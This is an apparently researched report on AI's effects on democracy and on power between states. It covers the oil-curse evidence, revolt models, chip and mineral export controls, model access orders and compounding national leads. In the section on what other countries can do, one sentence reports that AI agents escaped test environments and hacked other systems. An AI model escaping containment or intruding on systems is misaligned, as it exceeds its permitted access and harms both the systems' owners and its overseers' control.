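Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right that oil did not hinder democracy before about 1980, but wrong about the years since. As late as 1949, only four countries produced significant amounts of oil, and foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry, which by one estimate raised their share of the profit from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without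 much oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. Haber and Menaldo had inferred that oil did no harm because oil states became more democratic, but other countries had moved towards democracy much more.

Even so, the estimated effect is modest and depends on details such as the year chosen for the break. Oil income of about $2,600 more per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the break is in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is in 1984. Lall supported Andersen and Ross in 2017 after using a better method for missing data. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, suggest that researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier.

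Perhaps the most persuasive evidence comes from countries that are running out of oil. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries after their production peaked. Ten years later, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries. One would expect this if governments make concessions when they need their citizens' money again.

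Most of this evidence concerns dictatorships. Andersen and Ross accept that oil has no average effect on countries that are already democracies. Masi and Ricciuti found in *Oil discoveries and democracy* that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. The oil evidence is a better reason to expect AI to prolong existing dictatorships than to expect it to turn strong democracies into dictatorships. But it can't rule out the second possibility, because Norwegians, for example, kept their jobs and went on paying taxes after Norway found oil, so their government still needed them.

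The nationalisations of the 1970s also suggest that it matters who receives the income. Drago and Laine point out that oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's revenue, a far larger share than most rich countries get from taxes on company profits. If AI profits stay with a few private companies, governments will depend on those companies, which will gain leverage over the state and its citizens. If the state owns the AI, it may come to resemble Saudi Arabia, unless citizens already firmly control the state.

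### When the threat of revolt wins people the vote

Rulers who don't need taxes may still pay people to stay quiet. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, they fell from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think Oman's rulers spent more on welfare because they faced a credible threat of revolt.

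Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have modelled when such a threat leads to democracy and when it leads only to handouts. In their model, a rich elite rules and receives a share θ of the country's income. A revolt would destroy a share μ of the economy and leave the rest to the citizens. They gain from revolting if

1 − μ > 1 − θ, or more simply θ > μ

Suppose output is $100, of which the elite gets $40 and citizens get $60. A revolt would destroy half the economy and give citizens the remaining $50, so they don't revolt. If AI raises the elite's share to $80 of the same $100, citizens get $20 and would gain $30 by revolting.

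The elite can try to buy citizens off, but they cannot rely on it to keep paying once the threat of revolt has passed. Suppose it pays them enough to bring them up to $60 in any year when they could revolt, and lets them fall back to $20 in other years. If they could revolt in only one year in ten, they would average $24, which is less than the $50 they could get by revolting now, so they would want something that lasts, such as the right to vote on taxes. If they could revolt in nine years out of ten, they would average $56, and the elite could keep them quiet without giving up power. In this model, then, democracy results from an occasional threat of revolt rather than a constant one.

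Citizens in the model have leverage because they could overthrow the government, whether or not anyone needs their work. AI would give them more to gain from a revolt, but surveillance and autonomous weapons could make a revolt much more likely to fail. If it succeeds only one time in ten and leaves citizens with $10 when it fails, they can expect $14 on average, less than the $20 they already have. The elite could then keep 80% of income indefinitely. Unemployment would still weaken citizens, because they could no longer call a general strike like the one that won Finns the vote, but AI's effect on policing may matter more.

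In the same model, a democracy falls when the elite would save more in taxes by staging a coup than the coup would cost. Extreme inequality increases the possible saving, and obedient machines could reduce the cost.

Aidt and Jensen's evidence that unrest abroad sped up voting reform in Europe fits this model, but governments also extended the vote for reasons other than fear of revolution. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a campaign of mass petitions that raised no such fear.

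### What conscripts won, and what they kept

Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage have the best evidence that soldiers gained from being needed. They studied inheritance taxes in about 20 countries between 1816 and 2000, comparing countries that extended the vote or mobilised for a mass war with countries that didn't. Mass wars led to much higher taxes on large inheritances, while extending the vote had little effect. They explain this by a sense that if the state forces ordinary men to fight, it is only fair to make the rich pay. In the US, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

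The vote alone may not secure citizens a share of AI's gains. Democracy did survive the decline of mass armies, which began long before AI. The US lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, and 18-year-olds still have the vote. But the top rate of federal income tax has fallen from 70% to 37% since then.

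Even a small army is made up of people who can refuse orders. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The special forces commander later testified that the president had ordered him to drag legislators out of the chamber, and that he had not carried out the order. The president denied giving such an order. The legislators voted down martial law within hours.

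A president with obedient machines might have succeeded. AI probably differs most from earlier technology in this respect, since tanks and telephones still needed people to use them. But developers don't have to design military AI to obey one man. They could train it to refuse illegal orders, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened 20-year-old soldier. A lot would then depend on who could check or change that training.

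### Votes, property and time

Governments already answer to millions of people whose work they don't need. Most pensioners no longer work and will never fight in a war, yet Social Security, which mainly pays pensions, is the largest US federal programme, and politicians are afraid to cut it because older people vote. The comparison is imperfect because pensioners have allies among workers who expect to retire one day. Under full automation, almost everyone would be in the pensioners' position, so people whose work isn't needed would make up almost the entire electorate.

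The rights to vote and to go to court don't depend on what a person produces, but they do require officials, police and soldiers to carry out decisions that powerful people oppose. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this everyday cooperation may do more than elections to keep governments accountable. If so, automating a ministry or a police force may weaken democracy more than automating a car factory.

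People also have some leverage as customers, since consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, but that leverage depends on having money to spend. Drago and Laine think much of an automated economy could serve governments, companies and rich owners, who might rather fund projects such as a Mars colony than consumer businesses such as cafés. Owning shares would give people more lasting leverage, but the poorer half of US households own almost none.

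The best reply may be that people can act while governments and employers still need them. They could use that leverage to demand things that are hard to take back, such as property, constitutional rights and limits on AI in the police and army. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Those people may well interrupt it, as US towns tried to do when they voted to restrict data centres.

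Kulveit and colleagues expect such resistance to weaken as AI companies spend their growing profits on politics and as countries that hold back fall behind. Drago and Laine give an ancient example of how competition can reshape societies. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron made it possible to arm many foot soldiers, and power spread. If AI favours states that spend little on their people, those states might eventually dominate the rest. But competition between states is usually slow and leaves room for choice. Rich democracies spend about a fifth of their output on pensions, health care and benefits, and none has yet lost its independence as a result.

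### What parliaments and the public want so far

Parliaments talk far more about adopting AI than about compensating people who lose work to it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. The researchers used a language model to classify what speakers said about AI and work. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% concerned promoting or investing in AI, 21.8% regulating or restricting it, and 20.6% training. Only 2.3% concerned compensation, such as unemployment benefits or a basic income.

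These figures may partly reflect timing, since few people have clearly lost their jobs to AI and legislators seldom debate a problem before it arrives. Speeches on AI and work still made up less than 1% of the total in 2026. But parties already differ. Conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats mostly favour adoption. The radical right does too, although workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for it. The radical left most clearly supports restrictions. Parties in government are more enthusiastic about AI than those in opposition.

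Compensation might not satisfy people. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the US, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the study. Most workers said they would leave their job if they received their full salary as a guaranteed income. But 20% would stay even if the guaranteed income were 120% of their salary, and this share was about the same at low and high incomes. Only about a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the money. The rest cared most about its purpose, the company of others or their status.

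Jacobs found that people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and believed more strongly that the system is "rigged". This link was strongest among people who worked for reasons other than money. Jacobs can't tell whether fear of AI causes the pessimism, because gloomy people may expect the worst from both AI and politics. If fear of AI is the cause, voters could still turn against a government that pays them well for doing nothing.

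Americans were already wary of AI before the agents of 2026. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Congress had passed no general law on AI safety by December 2026, when the US economy still depended on Americans' work.

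## Chips, electricity and model access as means of pressure between states

A government that controls something other countries need can threaten to withhold it. In the competition over AI, the US has done this with chips and China with minerals. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why only some countries can do this. Networks of trade, finance and communication tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs have most of the connections. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over the hub and the institutions to use that authority. It can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's cases is SWIFT, the Belgian service that carries banks' payment messages. The US searched SWIFT's records for terrorist money after 2001, and in 2012 the EU made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

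### What makes a chokepoint usable

A chokepoint gives a state more leverage the longer its target needs to find a substitute. Suppose a ban costs the target $2 billion a month and the supplier country $500 million a month in lost sales. If the target needs five years to develop a substitute, it will lose $120 billion and may concede a lot to end the ban. If it needs six months, it will lose $12 billion, and the supplier may never get the customer back. The supplier's government also has to track where the goods end up, or the target will buy them through a third country.

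The replacement times in this table are rough judgements.

| Item | Main suppliers | Time to replace | How easily a government can see and block trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for making the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands) | Many years | Easily, since each is the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers |
| Advanced AI chips | Nvidia and a few other designers, with TSMC (Taiwan) as manufacturer | Years | With difficulty, since chips are small and resellers are many |
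| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Years | With difficulty |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller companies | Months | Only if providers check who their customers are |
| Gallium | China | A few years | With difficulty, since traders can use third countries |
| Leading AI models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Months, for somewhat weaker models | Easily, though customers can hide where they are |

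A government can apply its laws well beyond its borders. ASML is Dutch, but its machines contain American parts, and the US claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology. In June 2026, it fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because two German subsidiaries had supplied sensors and software for the Chinese company Huawei, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The subsidiaries' plants relied on equipment covered by US rules.

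### Four years of US chip controls

The US first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China on 7 October 2022. Nvidia then designed slightly slower chips that stayed within the limits. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted those chips too, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In December 2024, the bureau extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment. In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued a rule that would have sorted all countries into three tiers with different access to chips, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

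In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, in return for 25% of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limited Nvidia's shipments to China to half the number of H200s it sold for use in the US, and required an independent American laboratory to test the chips first.

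Beijing then limited the imports itself. China's planning agency approved each purchase separately, and ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

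Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of compute. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), whereas leading US developers use more than 100,000 chips at a time. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In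 The Cloud* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some US-related companies. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the US needs the panopticon effect here to make its chokepoint work, because it has to identify users before it can cut them off.

### Whether the controls slow China down

Chinese developers seem to be short of chips. In a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, the company's founder told investors in May 2026 that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and got 16,000. Huawei could make about 750,000 that year for all of China's AI companies. Broadcom shipped slightly more than that number of Google's AI chips in a single quarter. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek had repeatedly tried to train a model on Huawei's chips before going back to Nvidia's.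 Zhipu, another Chinese developer, has reportedly delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

Smuggling weakens the controls, but nobody knows by how much. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. US officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. If he is right, they either rented the chips abroad or obtained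 them illegally.

Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, from June, performed about as well as an American one from the previous December. Other comparisons suggest a much smaller gap. An analyst cited in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) found that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind on one set of tests in September, down from 15% earlier in the year, and questioned whether the controls were useful. But when all the leading models score highly on a test, a difference of a few points can represent a lot of work.

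These figures cannot show what the controls achieved, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. US developers say Chinese companies have trained their models on the output of American models, which would keep the gap small even if the chip controls were working.

Critics argue that the controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips by guaranteeing customers for Huawei and other domestic manufacturers. Some US officials supported selling the H200 for this reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. They hoped that Chinese companies would keep buying American chips and invest less in replacements. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that this hope is no longer realistic. In 2015, seven years before the controls, China set targets for making its own chips, but having lost access to American chips once, it now has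 a much stronger reason to replace them.

Both sides may be right about different periods. The controls appear to deprive China of a lot of compute now, while any benefit to its chip industry will take years, particularly as China can't buy ASML's best chipmaking machines. DeepSeek's founder reportedly expected the shortage to last about three years. Whether delaying China is worthwhile depends on how long a lead in AI lasts.

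### China's hold on minerals

China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and 36% of its mined antimony, both used in semiconductors or military equipment, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US in retaliation for new chip controls. US imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico soon jumped, so some Chinese antimony was probably still reaching the US.

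Rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, gave China more leverage. China restricted exports of seven of them in April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs. In October, it announced controls on foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Like the US, China was claiming authority over goods made in other countries. Trump threatened a 100% tariff, but within weeks he and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls, and the US postponed for a year a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms.

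The prospect of losing these minerals may still restrain the US. Trump suggested in November 2026 that the Commerce Department may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, ETV Bharat reports. China is also holding back. Days after threatening countermeasures against the new rule on rented chips, it extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to 27 January 2027. Exporters still need licences, and sales to the US military remain illegal, according to an analyst in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

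China's leverage over minerals will probably fade sooner than American leverage over chips. Other countries know how to mine and refine these metals, and a ban makes doing so more profitable, but copying ASML's chipmaking machines is much harder.

### Cutting off access to models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, as Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic disabled both models, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality. The department lifted the order at the end of the month, after Anthropic dealt with concerns that people could get around the models' safeguards. The order was about misuse rather than diplomacy, but foreign customers now know they can lose a model overnight. Most could switch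 to a slightly weaker one the same day, which limits how much pressure a state can apply with such an order.

China may restrict its models too. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Companies would need a licence to transfer the weights or source code of a model abroad if it meets any of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 calculations
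- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage

No released Chinese model appears to meet the first condition, but four meet the second, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). China would ban all exports of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

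The controls have broad exemptions and would not cover technology that is already public or foreigners' use of Chinese models through a website or app. Open-source projects could get automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, while ChinaTalk notes that China has used the same list in recent years for technologies that give it leverage over other countries.

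Open-weight models are a weak means of pressure because China can't take back models that people in other countries have already downloaded. It could only withhold new versions. China's new export controls may matter more for the ownership of AI companies. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing made the companies reverse the deal. Under the new controls, such a sale would need an export licence.

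### Electricity as a national advantage

A country with spare electricity can offer it to companies that have chips but nowhere to run them, though no country can cut off the electricity of a rival across an ocean.

China added more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about ten times as much as the US. Most of it was solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time, so consumption is a better comparison. China's electricity use grew by about 500 terawatt-hours that year, more than twice what all US data centres used in 2024. In the US, new power plants often wait years for a grid connection. The grid operator PJM is already short of capacity, and the shortage raises household bills.

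But electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. If Huawei makes 750,000 AI chips in a year and each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, they will all draw only about 1.1 gigawatts in total. Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* against mistaking China's resources for useful capabilities, and power is an example. Plentiful electricity does let China use less efficient chips. For the 1-gigawatt site described earlier, with $40 billion of buildings and chips, doubling the electricity bill would raise yearly costs by only about 6%. China's advantage in power would matter far more if it could make enough chips.

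The Gulf states have energy and capital but make no advanced chips. In May 2025, the US and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts of power. The UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and it promised to invest in US data centres in return. The Emirati AI company G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment to win American partners, which was a political gain for the US. Under the November 2026 rule, advanced chips for the UAE need a licence unless everyone involved has approval in advance.

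Once the chips are in Abu Dhabi, the UAE has some leverage of its own, since it could cut the power or seize the site. But it would then get no new chips, and the old ones would be obsolete within a few years.

### What other countries can do

The EU plans seven "gigafactories", large computing centres that would cost about €30 billion. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments alone are more than 20 times that amount. The centres could keep European companies and researchers working if they lost access to American cloud services, but Europe would still depend on foreign chips.

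The EU has more leverage as a market of 450 million people. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer that earns $8 billion a year in the EU would probably accept rules that cost it $1 billion. But blocking a model would also hurt the European companies that use it, so the threat is most credible when another developer offers a similar one. The US might also retaliate, as it did when Canada taxed digital companies. An early test may be the Commission's reported plan to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

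The Netherlands is home to ASML but can't freely use the company as leverage. Under US pressure, it has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and some US senators want to force the Netherlands and Japan to match all American restrictions on chip-making equipment. US rules can also hurt close partners. Holland & Knight points out that the November rule denies chip designers based in Israel a status that exempts designers in many other friendly countries from a new licence requirement.

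Countries can protect themselves by running open-weight models on their own computers. According to Epoch AI, the best of these have been about four months behind the leading closed models in 2026. But many come from China, so Indian companies that use them are now uncertain about future versions, as Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. A country can also specialise in something others need, as South Korea has with memory chips.

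Countries could also act together. The political scientist Victor Cha proposed in 2023 that countries facing Chinese economic pressure should promise to retaliate jointly, because China depends on some of their exports. The same approach might work against American pressure, but it would require countries that compete for the same chips to refuse separate deals like the UAE's.

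## Whether a national lead in AI grows or fades

A government that withholds chips or models from a rival is betting that its own lead will last long enough to matter. A lead of a few months today could make one country dominant for decades if being ahead in AI helps a country get further ahead, but it may make little difference if rivals can copy the leader cheaply.

### How a lead could compound

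The most direct way for a lead to grow is for AI to do AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

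This doesn't mean that research went 26% faster. If the work Claude led had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Further gains depend partly on judgement. In Anthropic's tests at difficult points in real research projects, Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

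Money can widen a lead too, because better models attract customers and investors, who pay for the compute to train the next ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 went to the US and about 10% to China. But new capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, about 60% of all AI compute is less than a year old, so a country that got most of the new chips for a year or two could overtake one that started far ahead.

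Automated production could turn a lead in AI into a lead in output. Suppose a country with 26% of world output, roughly the US share, grew by 20% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%.

| Year | Leader's output | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 74 | 26% |
| 5 | 65 | 86 | 43% |
| 7 | 93 | 91 | 51% |
| 10 | 161 | 99 | 62% |

No large economy has ever grown by 20% a year for a decade. The example also assumes that almost none of the benefit reaches other countries. If they bought or copied enough AI to grow by 10% a year, the leader would need 12 years instead of seven to pass half of world output. If they matched the leader's 20% growth from year five, its share would stay at 43%.

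### Whether one country could outgrow all the others

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative analysis from a research organisation, considers a world in which growth itself accelerates. Under full automation, a country can spend its output on more robots and chips, which do more work and produce more output. A larger economy might then grow faster than a smaller one. The analysis illustrates this with

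Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60, another starts with 40, and k is 0.001. They begin by growing at 6% and 4% a year. After 10 years they produce 150 and 67, and after 15 years 600 and 100, so the larger group's share has risen from 60% to 86%. Output becomes infinite in the 17th year, so the equation can only hold for a while.

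If the US, which produces a quarter of world output, stopped trading while everyone else continued, the others would together form a larger economy and grow faster. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought finds it plausible that AI could raise the US share above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

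Cutting off trade would reduce a country's output, because no country makes everything it needs. The US, for example, would have to work out how to build ASML's chip-making machines. Forethought thinks a leader might accept that loss. Even if output fell to a third of its previous level everywhere, the leader would still have more than half of the world's output, and very fast growth would soon make up the loss.

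Copying is a more serious obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US, so American AI companies would earn most by selling their services abroad. Their AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories. Germany would then have robots that could build more robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is an effort by the US and its allies to exclude authoritarian countries.

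A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that secrets will be easier to keep once AI does the research, because no people will know them and be able to leak them. That might protect a training method, but a rival can still buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

Members of a dominant alliance would also have reason to fear one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. A shared ideology might hold the alliance together, and a single country has a government that could prevent such a split. Even so, the leader's growth would slow as it ran out of things to invent, and others could catch up. Forethought suggests that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system's energy first, since only about a billionth of the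 sun's output reaches Earth.

### What helps others catch up

Developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). American companies can make distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with such measures, according to Tom's Hardware. But developers also learn from what their rivals publish. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which others found much easier to reproduce after OpenAI showed that the model did better when given more computing time to answer.

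Falling prices help countries that only want to use AI, not develop it. If the cost of a given ability drops 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, work that costs companies in the leading country $1,000 today will cost companies in a follower country about $77 in a year. An open-weight model also lets the follower run that work on its own computers. This may be enough for the follower to keep up economically if, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history, countries gain more from using such technologies widely than from inventing them first.

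Researchers can take knowledge with them when they move, but so far they mostly strengthen the US. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, and that researchers of Chinese origin make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the US. Leading Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as their US counterparts and have less compute to offer. Some prominent people have gone back to China, including the head of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Many more could follow if the US government made Chinese researchers unwelcome.

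Physical limits slow the leader as well. A million AI researchers would still have to share chips for their experiments, and wait months for a training run and years for a clinical trial or a new power line. The leader may also need its rival's goods. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan says the American AI boom relies on many data-centre components from China, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

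### How far China is behind

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models about six to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware. The analyst Dan Wang puts the US lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro matched one proprietary American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but it still trails the leaders.

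Reports disagree about how far US models lead Chinese ones, even on the same index. In late November, Tom's Hardware gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 47. A week later, EconoTimes put the gap between Kimi and the best closed models at 11 to 12 points. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an even smaller gap, which one analyst found in September by comparing LiveBench scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model. But DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points on that test than Anthropic's did.

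China is further behind in some abilities than in others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In a test of whether models could exploit 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

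The gap between the US and China is close to its average since 2023, even though the US has about seven times as much compute. This suggests that copying and China's own research have so far roughly offset the American advantage. But the difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If AI research became twice as fast, a country that remained seven months behind would be missing twice as much progress.

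### What happens to poorer countries

Many poorer countries earn money by doing work more cheaply than rich ones. Suppose a customer support worker costs $30 an hour in Ohio and $8 in Manila. AI that does the same work for $15 an hour threatens the job in Ohio but not the one in Manila. At $5 an hour, it threatens both. At the rate AI prices are falling, the drop from $15 to $5 could take less than a year.

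In 2020, Cristian Alonso and colleagues at the IMF modelled what happens when robots improve in a world with one rich and one poor country. Wages are higher in the rich country, so its firms use more robots and gain more from the improvement. Investors then move money there from the poor country, whose output can fall for a time. The poor country's exports may also lose value, because robots can now do the unskilled work that goes into them. A 2025 IMF study of current AI estimated that poor countries would gain but fall further behind, because growth could rise by more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones. This is partly because rich countries have more office work and better access to the technology.

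The evidence from call centres is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour, and less experienced agents gained the most. Replacing agents with AI has had less consistent results. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 agents, but it began hiring people again the next year after customers got worse service.

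Software outsourcing employs more than 5 million people in India. The country's largest IT company, Tata Consultancy Services, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, 2% of its staff, though its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch, not AI. That announcement predates the AI agents of 2026. Garment workers are probably safer from automation for now, because machines still handle soft cloth badly.

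Cheap expertise could help poor countries most, because they have so few experts. In a 2025 study of about 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with an AI assistant from OpenAI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI helped run the study. But in an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, AI business advice had no effect on average, because it raised results by about 15% for those who were already doing well and lowered them by about 8% for the others.

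A country with better clinics and healthier residents could still struggle to pay for imports if it has lost export income. Its growth might also slow. On Forethought's podcast, the economist Philip Trammell discusses why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones. In the past, investors built factories in poor countries because wages there were low. If factories need hardly any workers, investors have less reason to build there. But competition between the US and China gives some poorer countries a little leverage. When Huawei bid to build AI data centres for Egypt's government, US officials rushed to prepare a counteroffer, NDTV reports.

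### Why a larger economy does not quickly mean a stronger army

AI has considerably changed parts of war. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have added software that steers the drone on the last stretch to its target. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

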